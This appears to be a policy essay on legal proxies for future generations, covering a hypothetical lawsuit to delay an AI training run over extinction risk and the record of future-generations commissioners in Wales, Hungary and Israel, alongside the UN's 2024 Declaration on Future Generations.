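Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed more than 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world. They asked whether existing law gives a reasonable basis for letting various groups bring a lawsuit. The Environmental Law Institute reports the shares who agreed:

| Group | Reasonable basis for standing |
|---|---|
| People in the country concerned | 99% |
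| People in other countries | 90% |
| The environment | 74% |
| People alive at some point in the next century | 68% |
| Animals | 59% |
| People alive more than a century ahead | 51% |

These numbers are surprisingly high given how rarely courts have agreed. A "reasonable" basis is a low bar, since lawyers often think a losing argument was reasonable. The question also did not distinguish people who will exist anyway from people whose existence is at stake. A professor could say yes while thinking of people harmed by a leaking waste store in 2090, without believing that anyone could sue over extinction.

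The academics also rated, from 0 to 100, how well their country's law protects different groups and how well it should. *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Martinez and Winter, 2022) reports that they wanted people in the far future to have two and a half to three times the protection they thought such people have now. More than 1,000 American adults gave similar answers in a separate survey. Martinez and Winter call this "a democratic mandate", which goes too far, because neither question mentioned what people would have to give up for the extra protection.

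In the survey, 74.5% of the academics agreed that the law can predictably influence the world more than 100 years ahead, and 40.9% agreed for more than 1,000 years. Asked about specific dangers, 84% thought workable legal mechanisms existed for climate change, 66% for nuclear war and 56% for AI, the lowest of the seven topics. They answered before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, at a time when few of them had much reason to think about advanced AI.

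### A suit over AI and extinction

No court appears to have ruled on a claim that an AI system might end humanity. The closest anyone seems to have come is in a criminal case against members of the protest group Stop AI, who were charged over blockades at OpenAI's San Francisco offices and said in 2025 that they would argue they had acted to prevent human extinction. A defendant does not need standing, so this defense is one way to put the question to a jury.

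People have sued over the risk of extinction from another technology, however. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a court in Hawaii to stop American participation in the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the Swiss border, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They lost, and in 2010 an appeals court found that Wagner had shown only a speculative fear. It added that the American government did not control the European laboratory that built the collider, so the government would not have been the cause if the collider had destroyed the Earth. The same year, Germany's constitutional court rejected a similar complaint. It held that a claimant must give a coherent account of how the danger would arise, even if the feared harm is the destruction of the Earth, because otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a terrible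 enough result.

Suppose a student and an association for future generations ask an American federal court to delay an AI developer's next training run by two months. They claim that extra testing during the delay would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.

The student can point to an injury of her own, a 1-in-1,000 chance that the run will kill her. The size of that risk would not by itself stop her from suing. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group sue over a pesticide rule that raised each person's risk of a non-fatal skin cancer by about 1 in 200,000, because a few of the group's half a million members would probably get it. But the cancer figure was based on a government agency's methods, and nobody has a method like that for AI. The developer would argue that her death depends on a long chain of events, in which the system turns out to be dangerous,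 the safeguards fail and nobody manages to shut it down. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists could not sue over government surveillance they feared, because their fear rested on that sort of chain.

Still, she would have better evidence than Wagner, whose fears physicists had studied and dismissed. She could call industry researchers who take the danger seriously, and quote the heads of AI companies. If she got past the first hearing, she could demand the developer's internal safety documents, which might be worth as much to her as winning.

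The association would do worse, because the future people it represents could show no injury, whether or not humanity survived. An American judge would allow the association to sue only through a living member like the student.

The student would next have to show that the developer's run, and not AI in general, caused the danger to her. The developer would answer that its rivals are a few months behind and one of them would build the same system anyway. American courts have sometimes accepted that slowing a danger is enough, as the Supreme Court did in 2007 when it let Massachusetts sue over car emissions. But the order could increase the risk if a more careless rival took the lead during the delay. A judge would have to choose between experts who disagreed about this, with no past cases to go on.

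The remedy is the easier part, because ordering one company to wait two months is far simpler than supervising a national energy plan, the request that defeated the claimants in *Juliana*. The judge could issue a temporary order within days, although it would normally last no more than two weeks before a fuller hearing. Claimants usually have to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, the bond could be more than any student or charity could raise, unless the judge set it very low. The claimant would also have to know that the training run was coming, and developers rarely announce runs in advance.

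A guardian suing for future generations would also need a law that the developer had broken. California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. The guardian could try public nuisance, an old rule against endangering the community, but a private person who sues under it normally has to have suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else, and extinction would harm everyone in the same way. An attorney general does not have to meet that requirement, so an elected official who answers to living voters would be better placed to sue than any guardian of the unborn.

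If the student overcame all this, the interests of future people might affect the outcome. A judge deciding whether to order a delay weighs the harm to each side and the public interest, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1972 that someone who has standing through her own injury may also argue for the public interest. By the earlier arithmetic, a two-month delay has to cut the risk by about 0.13 percentage points to be worthwhile for the living, but by less than 0.002 points if later generations count and humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years. The student's 0.1 points falls between the two, so the judge should refuse the order if "the public" means only the living and grant it if "the public" includes later generations.

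## Wales: a commissioner who advises and reports

Since 2016, Wales has had an official whose job is to speak for future generations. The Welsh parliament, now called the Senedd, created the post of Future Generations Commissioner in the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. Sophie Howe held it first, and Derek Walker took over in 2023 for a term that runs until 2030. A commissioner can object to a decision without showing a judge that it has injured anyone, but public bodies can consider the objection and go ahead anyway.

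### How the Act works

The Act covers 56 public bodies. According to Senedd Research's *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, they include the Welsh ministers, local councils, health boards, fire authorities, the environmental regulator and the National Library of Wales.

Each body must work towards seven goals for Wales: prosperity, resilience, better health, greater equality, cohesive communities, a thriving culture and Welsh language, and global responsibility. It sets and publishes its own objectives for reaching these goals, takes reasonable steps to meet them and reports on its progress every year. For instance, a health board might aim to reduce childhood obesity, and a council might aim to protect riverside villages from floods.

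A body must try to meet present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The Act gives officials five ways of doing this. They should think about the long term, prevent problems, consider how their plans affect the other goals, work with other organisations and involve the public.

These duties govern how officials reach a decision and leave the outcome open. For example, a council might allow cheap houses on land that will probably flood by 2090. If it carefully considered the people who will live there then and still thought the houses were worth building, it may well have complied with the Act.

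The commissioner can give advice, do research, monitor whether bodies meet their objectives and publish a report with recommendations a year before each Welsh election. The commissioner's strongest power is to conduct a formal investigation under section 20 of the Act. Public bodies must take part, provide evidence and respond to the recommendations. They are expected to follow a recommendation unless they have a good reason not to or find another way to deal with the problem, but they judge for themselves whether their reason is good.

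Howe used this power twice, first to investigate how public bodies buy goods and services, and then to investigate how the Welsh Government was applying the Act. Her staff held more than 40 evidence sessions for the government review, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review 2022*. Walker has not yet used the power, and told a Senedd committee, "it's not a strong power, but it is the strongest power that I have".

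Neither of them could halt a decision, fine a public body or take one to court. Walker's deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, compared the three kinds of commissioner in Wales for the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026). The Welsh Language Commissioner is a regulator who enforces legal standards, and the Children's Commissioner defends the rights of a particular group. The Future Generations Commissioner, the weakest of the three, acts more like a coach, promoting an idea and helping organisations put it into practice.

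### The cancelled motorway

Admirers of the Act often cite the case of the M4 relief road as a success. The Welsh Government wanted to build about 14 miles of new motorway south of Newport, a city where traffic regularly queues at a pair of tunnels. The route crossed the Gwent Levels, a wetland with several protected wildlife sites.

Howe gave evidence against the road at a public inquiry that ran from 2017 to 2018. She argued that the government had misread the Act by weighing the road's economic benefits against the damage to nature, when the Act asks public bodies to improve economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being together. She also called on ministers to spend the money on trains, buses and cycling instead. The government's lawyers disputed her reading of the Act, and the planning inspector recommended building the road.

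In June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road, giving two reasons. The cabinet had concluded that, at about £1.6 billion, it would take too much money from other projects. Drakeford also said he would have refused it even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight than the inspector had to the harm to the Gwent Levels. Neither reason depended on Howe's interpretation of the Act.

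Howe may still have made a difference. She gave the road's opponents official support against the government's own project, and Drakeford's view of the environmental harm was closer to hers than to the inspector's. But wildlife groups had made the same case at the inquiry, and the cabinet had already decided that it could not afford the road. Howe and other witnesses later told the Senedd committee that it is hard to prove that anyone made a decision because of the Act. If Drakeford had found the money and approved the road, Howe could only have published her disagreement.

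The government was also unusually easy to persuade, because it would have had to pay for the road. A company that expects to earn billions from an AI system has no such reason to abandon it.

### What the recommendations achieved

Walker published 50 recommendations in April 2025, and 46 of them concerned the Welsh Government. Ministers answered each of the 46 in the Welsh Government's *Annex 1* (2026), shortly before the May 2026 election.

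| Ministers' answer | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 6 | Join a programme for reducing health inequality |
| Accepted | 12 | Appoint a "futures champion" in every public body |
| Accepted in principle | 12 | Set budgets for several years at a time |
| Under consideration | 12 | Free school meals for every child up to 16 |
| Not applicable | 3 | Set up a commission on AI |
| Rejected | 1 | Protect a growing share of spending for prevention |

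Ministers rejected only one recommendation, but their other answers are less favourable than they look. For example, Walker wanted public bodies to stop contributing to deforestation by 2028. Ministers marked this "adopted" because they already had a purchasing checklist that alerts buyers to the risk. He also wanted public bodies to set their budgets against the national measures of well-being. Ministers in effect rejected this, marking it "not applicable" and saying it might limit flexibility.

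Ministers acknowledged rejecting protected funding for prevention, which they said would take away institutions' control over their own budgets. For anyone worried about extinction, this is the most discouraging of the rejections, because people alive today would pay for prevention while most of the benefit comes later, and people rarely notice when a disaster has been prevented. Walker told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee (2026) in February that the government's response as a whole "could've been stronger". He has asked the new government for an updated response by 1 November.

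Other public bodies were more willing. By July 2026, 50 of the 56 had responded, 22% of the recommendations had been adopted and 30% accepted, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* briefing for the new ministers. Walker points to a 38% rise in the number of bodies accredited for paying the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate above the legal minimum. That is about five more bodies, since 13 were accredited when he published his report.

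The commissioner's best evidence concerns climate change. Before the report, about half of the 13 local boards that coordinate public services in Wales had assessed climate risks in their areas or were doing so. Now all of them are working on it, with his office's help. The result is modest, but it is a clear change that his office had asked for, on an issue that matters to people not yet born.

The Auditor General for Wales, Adrian Crompton, also examines how public bodies use the Act. In *No Time to Lose* (2025), he found that the Act was changing conversations and influencing long-term planning, but that some bodies had given it "little or no explicit consideration". He concluded that it was not producing the intended change across the whole public sector. Ministers accepted three of his four recommendations in principle and rejected the one about encouraging investment in prevention.

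The Senedd committee reached similar conclusions in March 2026. It heard from nearly 350 members of the public, as well as councils, charities and academics, and found that implementation had been too slow. Most of the public had barely heard of the Act, though they liked its aims once someone explained them. Several witnesses suspected that organisations had adopted the Act's language without changing their decisions, which the Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, called "future-generations washing".

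The way the office is funded further weakens the commissioner. Howe paid for her reviews partly from the office's reserves, but Walker can no longer keep any because accounting rules have changed. The Welsh Government funds his office, so he may have to ask ministers to pay for an investigation of their own conduct. The committee called this unacceptable and suggested the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner from 2030. The office has also raised £2.9 million from outside sources over nine years, mostly from sponsors of a leadership course for young people. If it ever advised on AI safety, it would have to be careful about taking such money from AI companies.

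### Whether anyone can enforce the Act

The Act gives nobody a right to sue when a public body neglects future generations. Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, told the committee that this was an "intentional policy choice".

In 2019 campaigners went to court to stop Neath Port Talbot council from closing a secondary school, arguing partly that the council had not complied with the Act. The High Court refused them permission to bring that argument to a full hearing. The judge thought the Act set a general, aspirational duty towards people as a class, and that a court case was not the way to enforce it. Climate Cymru and the Pembrokeshire Coast National Park were among those who told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that nobody had yet used the Act successfully to challenge a public body's decision.

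A refusal at that early stage doesn't bind later judges, and a better case might succeed. Caer Smyth, a law lecturer at Cardiff University, told the committee that some duties in the Act look suitable for courts to enforce, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working. Judges already enforce similar duties in environmental law. If a claimant won on this ground, the court would probably order the council to make the decision again properly, but the council could then reach the same decision.

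Witnesses disagreed about whether to make the Act stronger. Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental groups, said advice and guidance had been right for the first few years but were no longer enough. The association that represents Welsh councils said the Act contains no obvious way to test whether a decision helps reach the goals, and no consequence if it doesn't. Howe, Walker and Crompton all wanted to keep the emphasis on encouragement. The Welsh NHS Confederation and others feared that the threat of punishment would make officials concentrate on proving they had followed the rules.

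This fear has some basis, because a health board that expected a lawsuit would probably write longer reports and be less frank with the commissioner. But encouragement works best when an organisation already half agrees with the advice. Even Howe, who supports the current approach, wanted the power to go to court when a body failed to comply with a section 20 review. The committee went further and recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges against decisions that conflict with the Act's goals. Plaid Cymru, a Welsh nationalist party, promised in its manifesto to review the Act, so this may still happen.

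### What the office has said about AI

In the strategy he published after taking office, Walker named AI and food as his two areas of special attention. In the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Executive Summary Future Generations Report 2025* (2025), he found that the Welsh public sector was "not adequately prepared to harness the benefits and manage the risks" of AI. He recommended a commission to examine what AI would do to public services, the workforce and digital infrastructure, and to set a direction for using it ethically. Ministers marked this proposal "not applicable" because they already had an advisory group on AI and ethical guidelines for public bodies.

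By then the Welsh Government had its own *AI Plan for Wales*, published in November 2025, a week after the launch of an AI Growth Zone in north Wales (Nation.Cymru's *Welsh Government sets out long-term plan to harness AI for public services* (2025)). According to its impact assessment, the plan aims to use AI responsibly for economic growth, better public services and people's skills, "whilst ensuring equity for all".

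The office has put less work into AI than into food. Heledd Morgan, one of Walker's directors, told the Senedd committee in February 2026 that AI had been "a bit of a challenge" because her office was small and other organisations were already working on it. Her team has mostly brought people together. It sits on a government group that advises on AI, and it wants officials to weigh AI's effects on all seven goals, including the environment. Walker also helped with an online AI course for public servants.

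Neither the summary of the 2025 report nor the July 2026 briefing mentions human extinction or any other catastrophe caused by AI. The summary discusses extinction only in relation to wildlife, reporting that one in six species in Wales is at risk, including the Atlantic salmon and the curlew. In the briefing, Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, mentions AI once, as an area of focus. His summary of the year's work, published the same summer, covers heatwaves, rivers, wages and school vegetables, but not AI.

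This is a reasonable use of a small budget, because Walker can influence what Welsh schools serve for lunch but can do very little about how an American company trains a model. It also reflects how he chooses his subjects. He told the committee that his next section 20 review would be about something that "matters to the people of Wales", and that he would be guided partly by requests from public bodies and by letters to his office, which people not yet born cannot send. The committee thanked the children in its focus groups for representing the views of future generations, though those children are already alive.

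The Act also covers the well-being of people alive now, so campaigning for better pay is part of Walker's job. But a commissioner who must serve both present and future generations will tend to spend more time on people alive now, because they can complain.

### How far the Act reaches

The Act does not bind private companies. A few follow it voluntarily, including a building society, and the commissioner can advise businesses that ask for help. Welsh ministers can extend the Act to other organisations, but only for their public functions, so they could not extend it to an AI developer's decisions about training models.

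The Act doesn't bind the UK government either. Ministers in London control defence, national security, foreign policy and product safety, the powers a government would most likely use against a dangerous AI system. The AI Security Institute is part of the UK government, so Walker has no power to review its work.

The Act would probably come closest to affecting an AI developer through a planning decision. If a company wanted to build a data centre in Wales, a local council or the Welsh ministers would have to apply the Act when deciding whether to allow it. They could consider its demand for electricity and water, and what would happen to the site afterwards. But planning law is about the use of land, and the company would argue that the behaviour of a model trained inside the building is not a planning matter. It could also build the data centre outside Wales.

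The commissioner could still speak about extinction-level AI risk, because one of his duties is to act as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs. A strict reader might object that extinction leaves nobody with needs to meet. A mandate that named humanity's survival would answer that objection. In practice, few people would challenge the commissioner over this, because his advice isn't binding. An official who could halt a training run would quickly face the same argument in court.

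Walker would not need new powers to start work on extinction-level AI risk. Welsh ministers must publish a report on future trends within a year of each election, so the next one is due by May 2027. His staff contribute to the report through a forecasting network they run for public bodies, and could propose a chapter on that risk.

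## Hungary and Israel: offices that could intervene and did not last

Unlike the Welsh commissioner, Hungary's first commissioner for future generations could call on the owner of a factory that was illegally polluting a river to stop, and ask a court to ban the activity if the owner refused. He kept this power for less than four years. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a commission for future generations in 2001 that could delay bills, but appointed nobody to run it after its first commissioner's term ended. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) conclude in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* that politicians tend to reject such offices when they get too much power too early. Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future, which has little formal power, has lasted since 1993.

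### How Hungary chose its commissioner

A Hungarian civic group called Protect the Future campaigned for years to create the office. Its first bill failed in the early 2000s because the main opposition party would not support it. *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (Tóth Ambrusné, 2010), whose author worked as a legal adviser in the commissioner's office, describes how the campaigners won over all five parties in 2007. One party disliked the cost, so the campaigners proposed abolishing another official's post to make room. The main opposition party, Fidesz, liked the idea of a strong ombudsman who could investigate the government. As soon as the parties agreed, the campaigners called a press conference so that no party could easily back out. Parliament then passed the law almost unanimously.

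The president of Hungary nominated candidates for commissioner, and two-thirds of parliament had to approve them. Under the Hungarian Parliament's *Act LIX of 1993 on the Parliamentary Commissioner for Civil Rights* (1993), which the 2007 law amended, the commissioner had to be an experienced environmental lawyer who had held no political office in the previous four years. Parliament rejected the first three nominees, complaining that the president had not consulted the parties. It did not fill the post until May 2008, when it elected Sándor Fülöp for six years.

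Fülöp's task was to protect the right to a healthy environment, which living Hungarians already had under the constitution. The constitution did not mention future generations, but the Constitutional Court had ruled in 1994 that the state must preserve nature for them, so nobody had to decide whether unborn people have rights of their own. Germany's constitutional court later ruled that they do not. This legal basis also limited Fülöp to environmental matters, though he interpreted them broadly. He commented on the state budget and investigated railway timetables, because closing a line puts more cars on the road.

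### From a complaint to a court

Anyone could complain to the office for free, usually after going through the ordinary appeals to officials. The office could not take a case that was already before a court or one that officials had settled more than a year earlier. Fülöp could also start an investigation himself.

A team of lawyers and scientists then investigated the complaint, often by visiting the site and talking to residents. No one could withhold documents from them on grounds of business secrecy. If someone refused to cooperate, Fülöp could go to a Budapest court, which had to rule within eight days and whose decision was final. Before publishing its findings, the team sent a draft to everyone involved, including the alleged polluter, and considered their comments.

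If Fülöp found a violation, he could send a recommendation, which the recipient had to answer within 30 days but did not have to follow. He could call on a polluter to stop polluting and repair the damage, and demand a reply in as little as five days. If the reply did not satisfy him, he could ask a court to ban the activity. When an authority had issued an unlawful permit, he could ask the authority or its superiors to suspend the permit, and sue if they refused.

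Some later accounts overstate the first commissioner's power. Bandi writes in *The Hungarian Ombudsman for Future Generations* that he could "even veto" administrative decisions, and Jones and colleagues describe police backing for his calls for a halt. But under the 1993 Act he could only request a halt, which a court or another authority had to order. He could also give advice and sue.

The right to sue was still valuable because Fülöp, unlike an ordinary claimant in an American court, could act on illegal environmental damage even if it had not harmed him.

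By the end of 2009, Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations had received 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and completed 97, according to the office's *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (2010). The office published statements on 37 cases and found violations in 26. Authorities accepted its arguments about half the time. This was a reasonable record for a new office with 35 staff and a budget of about a million euros a year, though Tóth Ambrusné acknowledged a substantial backlog.

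Jones and colleagues say Fülöp handled more than 200 substantive legal cases a year. They seem to be counting investigations, because his office had joined only four lawsuits and started one by the time of its 2010 report.

Most of the complaints concerned town plans, noise, smells and traffic. In one village, the office found that officials had mishandled a man's complaint about noise from a playground opposite his house. As in Wales, people alive now took up much of the commissioner's time because they could complain. Fülöp tried to correct for this with research projects, including a national budget for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2049.

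Ministers sometimes sent him draft laws too late for a proper reply, and they excluded him completely from preparing Hungary's positions in the European Union, although the law entitled him to take part. The minister in charge of the prime minister's office repeatedly refused to hand over documents about Hungary's income from selling emission rights.

### The radar station above Pécs

Fülöp's clearest victory was against the Ministry of Defence, which wanted to build a radar station on Tubes, a hill above the city of Pécs (population about 160,000). The site was inside a protected zone for the city's drinking water. A Budapest court allowed the project, ruling that a special law exempting military buildings from construction rules also overrode the rules protecting water.

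The case then went to the Supreme Court, which cancelled the building permit. The ministry could in theory have applied again, but the defence minister announced that the radar would not be built on Tubes.

It is unclear how much Fülöp contributed to this outcome. In its report, the office claimed the final appeal as its own. In a 2010 interview with Johnson and Asquith, Fülöp said that the city and a campaign group had sued and that he had supported them with four long letters of legal argument. Either way, the people of Pécs already had an interest in clean water and a city government willing to fight for it. The case shows that a commissioner can help to defeat a ministry that invokes national defence, but it did not depend on anyone having a duty to future generations.

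He had less success against a large straw-burning power plant at Szerencs, near the Tokaj vineyards, which are a World Heritage site. The plant would have needed 200 lorry trips a day. The authorities rejected his recommendations, he lost in court, and the case went to the Supreme Court. By then, he told Johnson and Asquith, the project's financial backers seemed to have given up because of the long dispute. A long dispute can sometimes stop a project that needs outside money, even if the challenger loses in court.

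### Why Hungary merged its ombudsmen

Fidesz won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and wrote a new constitution, which took effect in January 2012. Until then, Hungary had four ombudsmen, for civil rights, data protection, national minorities and future generations. The new system had a single commissioner for fundamental rights, with one deputy for future generations and another for minorities, and data protection went to a separate authority. Fülöp resigned in 2012 because of the merger, according to the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *The Role of the Ombudsman*. His term would have run until 2014.

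Jones and colleagues think Fülöp's interference with government and business interests likely created pressure to weaken him, but they cite no official who said so. Bandi, whom parliament elected to the deputy's post in 2017, writes instead that the drafters of the constitution preferred one general office with deputies to several relatively strong specialist ombudsmen. His account isn't decisive either, because he owes his job to the new system and was describing other people's motives.

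The fate of the other ombudsmen fits Bandi's explanation better. The minorities ombudsman had weaker powers than Fülöp and lost his independence at the same time, so Fülöp's powers can't be the whole explanation. A government that disliked independent critics might well have wanted to be rid of all of them. Fidesz had supported a strong investigator of the government while in opposition, but had less reason to want one once it was in office.

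EU law gave limited protection to one of Hungary's four ombudsmen, the data protection commissioner, but the commissioner for future generations had no comparable protection. EU countries must keep their data protection authorities independent, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken this rule by ending the data protection commissioner's term early.

### What the deputy can do

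| | Commissioner, 2008–2011 | Deputy, since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | The president of Hungary | The commissioner for fundamental rights |
| Who elects | Two-thirds of parliament | Two-thirds of parliament |
| Investigations | Opened his own | Proposes them to the commissioner and takes part |
| Polluters | Could call on them to stop, then sue | No such power among the listed tasks |
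| Constitutional Court | Could apply himself | Proposes that the commissioner apply |
| Court cases over environmental permits | Could join or start them | Can seek to join them |
| Draft laws | Could comment and propose changes | Can comment and propose changes |

The deputy therefore needs the commissioner's agreement for the most important steps. The commissioner's independence is also in doubt. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2024) reported that international reviewers had downgraded the commissioner's office, which is Hungary's human rights institution, to "B" status, a sign that it is not independent enough.

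Even so, the deputies have had some successes. Bandi objected to a change in the law that would have let people dig wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The Constitutional Court struck the change down and, by his account, relied heavily on his arguments. After he brought the transport authorities and residents together, the government banned night flights at Budapest airport.

In 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled most of a set of amendments that had weakened the Forest Act. The commissioner had brought the case at the deputy's suggestion. The judges held that the state manages forests as a kind of trustee for future generations, and that present economic interests cannot override theirs. This resembles the family trusts in which English judges act for unborn descendants.

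The judges could rely on the new constitution, which describes forests, water and native species as the nation's common heritage and requires the state to preserve them for future generations. Fidesz had weakened the office but strengthened the law it relies on. I suspect the stronger law helped the deputies in cases about forests more than the weakening of the office hurt them, but it would not have helped them against a factory.

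Hungary still has an ombudsman for future generations. In a 2026 report published by Avosetta, a network of European environmental lawyers, he described a Constitutional Court ruling that part of a climate law had to be amended by the end of June. The government had not proposed an amendment, and nobody could force it to. More than 180 organisations had joined a campaign for a new climate law, and the ombudsman was commenting on their ideas.

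### Israel's commission

The Knesset chose Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge who had been legal adviser to its constitution committee, as its first commissioner. He served from 2002 to 2006. Like Fülöp, he could not have been recently active in party politics, and he had an advisory council of scientists, clergy and other public figures.

Shoham's mandate was much wider than Fülöp's, covering 12 policy areas, including science and technology. He worked inside parliament and dealt mainly with laws. He could give an opinion on any bill or regulation that he thought affected future generations, and he could propose bills himself. He could also require public bodies to give him information for this work. He had to report to the Knesset every year.

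Jones and colleagues say that Israel's commissioner had an effective veto over bills that harmed future generations. He had no vote, so this must have depended on timing. If a committee has to wait for the commissioner's opinion, he can delay a bill, and a bill delayed near the end of a parliamentary session may never pass. This was closer to a power to suspend decisions than anything Fülöp had, but it applied only to legislation, and a company would not have needed a bill to train a dangerous AI system.

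The commission had a mandate of only five years. When Shoham's term ended, nobody appointed a successor, so the commission lapsed without the Knesset having to vote to close it. An office that expires unless it is renewed is much easier to close than a permanent one.

Jones and colleagues give two reasons for the commission's closure. They say it was "apparently" about money, citing a brochure by the World Future Council, a group that campaigns for offices like this one. They also quote a 2013 paper by the Knesset's own research service, which says members felt that the commission had "received too much authority to interfere in their work". The research service is closer to the events than anyone else they cite, but it was writing about seven years later and did not show how many members felt this way. The two reasons are compatible, since wanting to save money is easier to admit in public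 than resenting criticism.

The evidence that the office's power led to its closure is stronger for Israel than for Hungary. Some Knesset members apparently complained about the Israeli commission's authority, while researchers have inferred a similar complaint in Hungary from what happened.

### Finland's committee

Finland's Committee for the Future has 17 members of parliament, drawn from the parties in proportion to their seats. Every four years the government publishes a report on the country's future, and the committee writes parliament's response. It also commissions research, consults the public, and chooses most of its own topics. It cannot block a law or take up a citizen's complaint.

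Jones and colleagues think the committee has had a substantial impact, because it has helped set parliament's agenda and governments have tended to adopt its responses. Their sources for this claim are from 2004 and 2006, so they provide little evidence about the past twenty years. A government can also adopt a response without changing much, as Welsh ministers did with several of their commissioner's recommendations.

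Finland's committee has probably lasted partly because its members are the people who would have to abolish it. It gives them a platform, and they have little reason to fear criticism they write themselves. This protects the committee from abolition but also means it represents future generations only loosely. If most Finns wanted a quick launch of superintelligence for the sake of their own health, nobody on the committee would have the job of objecting.

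### Whether power shortens an office's life

Jones and colleagues compare six institutions. The two with strong powers, in Israel and Hungary, ended, while the four with weaker powers, in Finland, Scotland, Singapore and Wales, were still running when the paper was written.

Six cases are very few. If two of the six institutions had been closed at random, the probability that both would be the strong ones is 1 in 15. That is suggestive, but another case in the same chapter weakens the evidence. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission could only advise and report, and the government scrapped it in 2010. Jones and colleagues leave it out of the six because it had no explicit mandate for future generations. Including it makes seven institutions and three closures, and raises the probability that chance alone would have closed both strong ones to 1 in 7.

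The comparison has other problems. The Welsh office was only about a year old when Jones and colleagues wrote, so there had been little time to close it, though it has since lasted a decade. They also count longevity as a sign of success, which favours weak offices if weak offices last longer. Both closures followed elections that changed the parliament, so the offices' age and the change of politicians could explain the closures as well as the offices' powers could.

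Jones and colleagues recommend cross-party support as a protection, but Hungary's office had it and still lost its independence four years later. Initial support seems to offer little protection if the supporters can easily change their minds.

Constitutional courts and central banks regularly stop governments from doing popular things, yet many have survived for generations. Living people, such as claimants who rely on the courts, would complain loudly if these bodies disappeared. An office for future generations relies mostly on campaigners to defend it. Hungary's commissioner had the support of environmental groups and some grateful towns, but that wasn't enough against a two-thirds majority.

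The evidence supports the claim that an office that annoys the government needs protection the government can't easily remove, which neither the Hungarian nor the Israeli office had. The broader claim that strong offices close and weak ones survive is plausible, but it goes beyond this evidence. The need for protection is a serious problem for a proxy on extinction-level AI risk, because she would annoy governments and companies most when she asked for the most costly delays.

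### Which office considered catastrophic risks

Jones and colleagues report that only one of the six institutions, Israel's commission, had explicitly considered global catastrophic or existential risks. Their evidence is that the explanatory notes to the Knesset law mention possible harm from genetic engineering and other new technologies. They call this the closest any of the six came to existential risk. The notes show what the drafters had in mind, but not whether Shoham ever worked on the subject.

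They also say that the other institutions considered only environmental risks, which is too strong. By their own description, Finland's committee has to cover the effects of technology on society, and they praise the methods of Singapore's centre as suited to unlikely disasters. Fülöp's office dealt with genetically modified crops, a radioactive waste store and the expansion of a nuclear power plant in Slovakia. But none of this is work on human extinction, and the important finding still holds, that no office for future generations in the study appears to have examined it.

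Jones and colleagues recommended that any new British institution have an explicit mandate to consider existential risks from technology. They advised against giving it strong powers at first, and rejected a proposal by the philosopher Rupert Read for "Guardians", citizens chosen by lot who could veto laws that threatened the basic needs of future people. They wanted to start with a group of interested members of parliament and add a formal committee later. The group started in October 2017, with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge as its secretariat. Such groups can invite ministers to meetings but can't require them to attend.

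## The UN Declaration on Future Generations and the proposed envoy

A national office can at best influence the companies in its own country, but an AI system that ended humanity would affect every country. The United Nations is the obvious place to look for a proxy with wider reach. On 22 September 2024, at a summit in New York, its member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a special envoy to promote it, but by late 2026 he had not appointed one.

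### What governments promised

The Declaration defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". A strict reader could argue that this excludes the people who would never be born if an AI system killed everyone, since they would not inherit the planet. The Maastricht Principles have the same gap.

The United Nations declaration contains ten guiding principles, 13 pledges and a list of actions for carrying them out. The principles cover peace, human rights, poverty, families, the environment, technology, women's equality, disabled people, racism and international cooperation. Much of this is already part of the UN's usual work. According to the preamble, it belongs in the declaration because peace, development and human rights today are the best protection for people born later. This is reasonable, but a government could keep most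 of these promises without considering future generations.

The Declaration discusses technology mainly in two places. One principle favours the "responsible and ethical use" of science and technology. In one pledge, governments undertake to enjoy the benefits of new technologies and "mitigate the associated risks" through fair and effective governance. Both passages deal largely with sharing technology between rich and poor countries. Neither mentions AI, and the Declaration does not mention human extinction, although UNESCO's members had included the perpetuation of humankind in their own declaration in 1997.

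An advocate worried about AI could still cite two of the Declaration's commitments. Governments say they will ensure that future generations have the opportunity to "thrive in prosperity", which extinction would prevent, though the rest of that sentence is about poverty and inequality. Their promise to invest in preparing for "future global shocks" is more useful because it covers avoiding such risks as well as responding to them.

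AI developers have no duties under the Declaration. Governments promise to cooperate and exchange good ideas with the private sector. The only private bodies they directly urge to act are those holding cultural property that other countries want back.

Member states adopted the Declaration without a vote, as an annex to the General Assembly resolution containing the Pact for the Future, according to the catalogue entry for the UN's *The Pact for the Future* (2024). The Pact contains commitments on peace, development and UN reform, and its other annex, the Global Digital Compact, deals with AI. The resolution is a recommendation, so a state breaks no law by ignoring it. One delegation noted the Pact's "non-binding nature" during a committee's discussion of the 2026 budget, according to the UN's *Draft report* (2025). Russia asked the same committee to record its reservations about carrying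 out parts of the Pact, including those on disarmament and human rights (UN, 2025).

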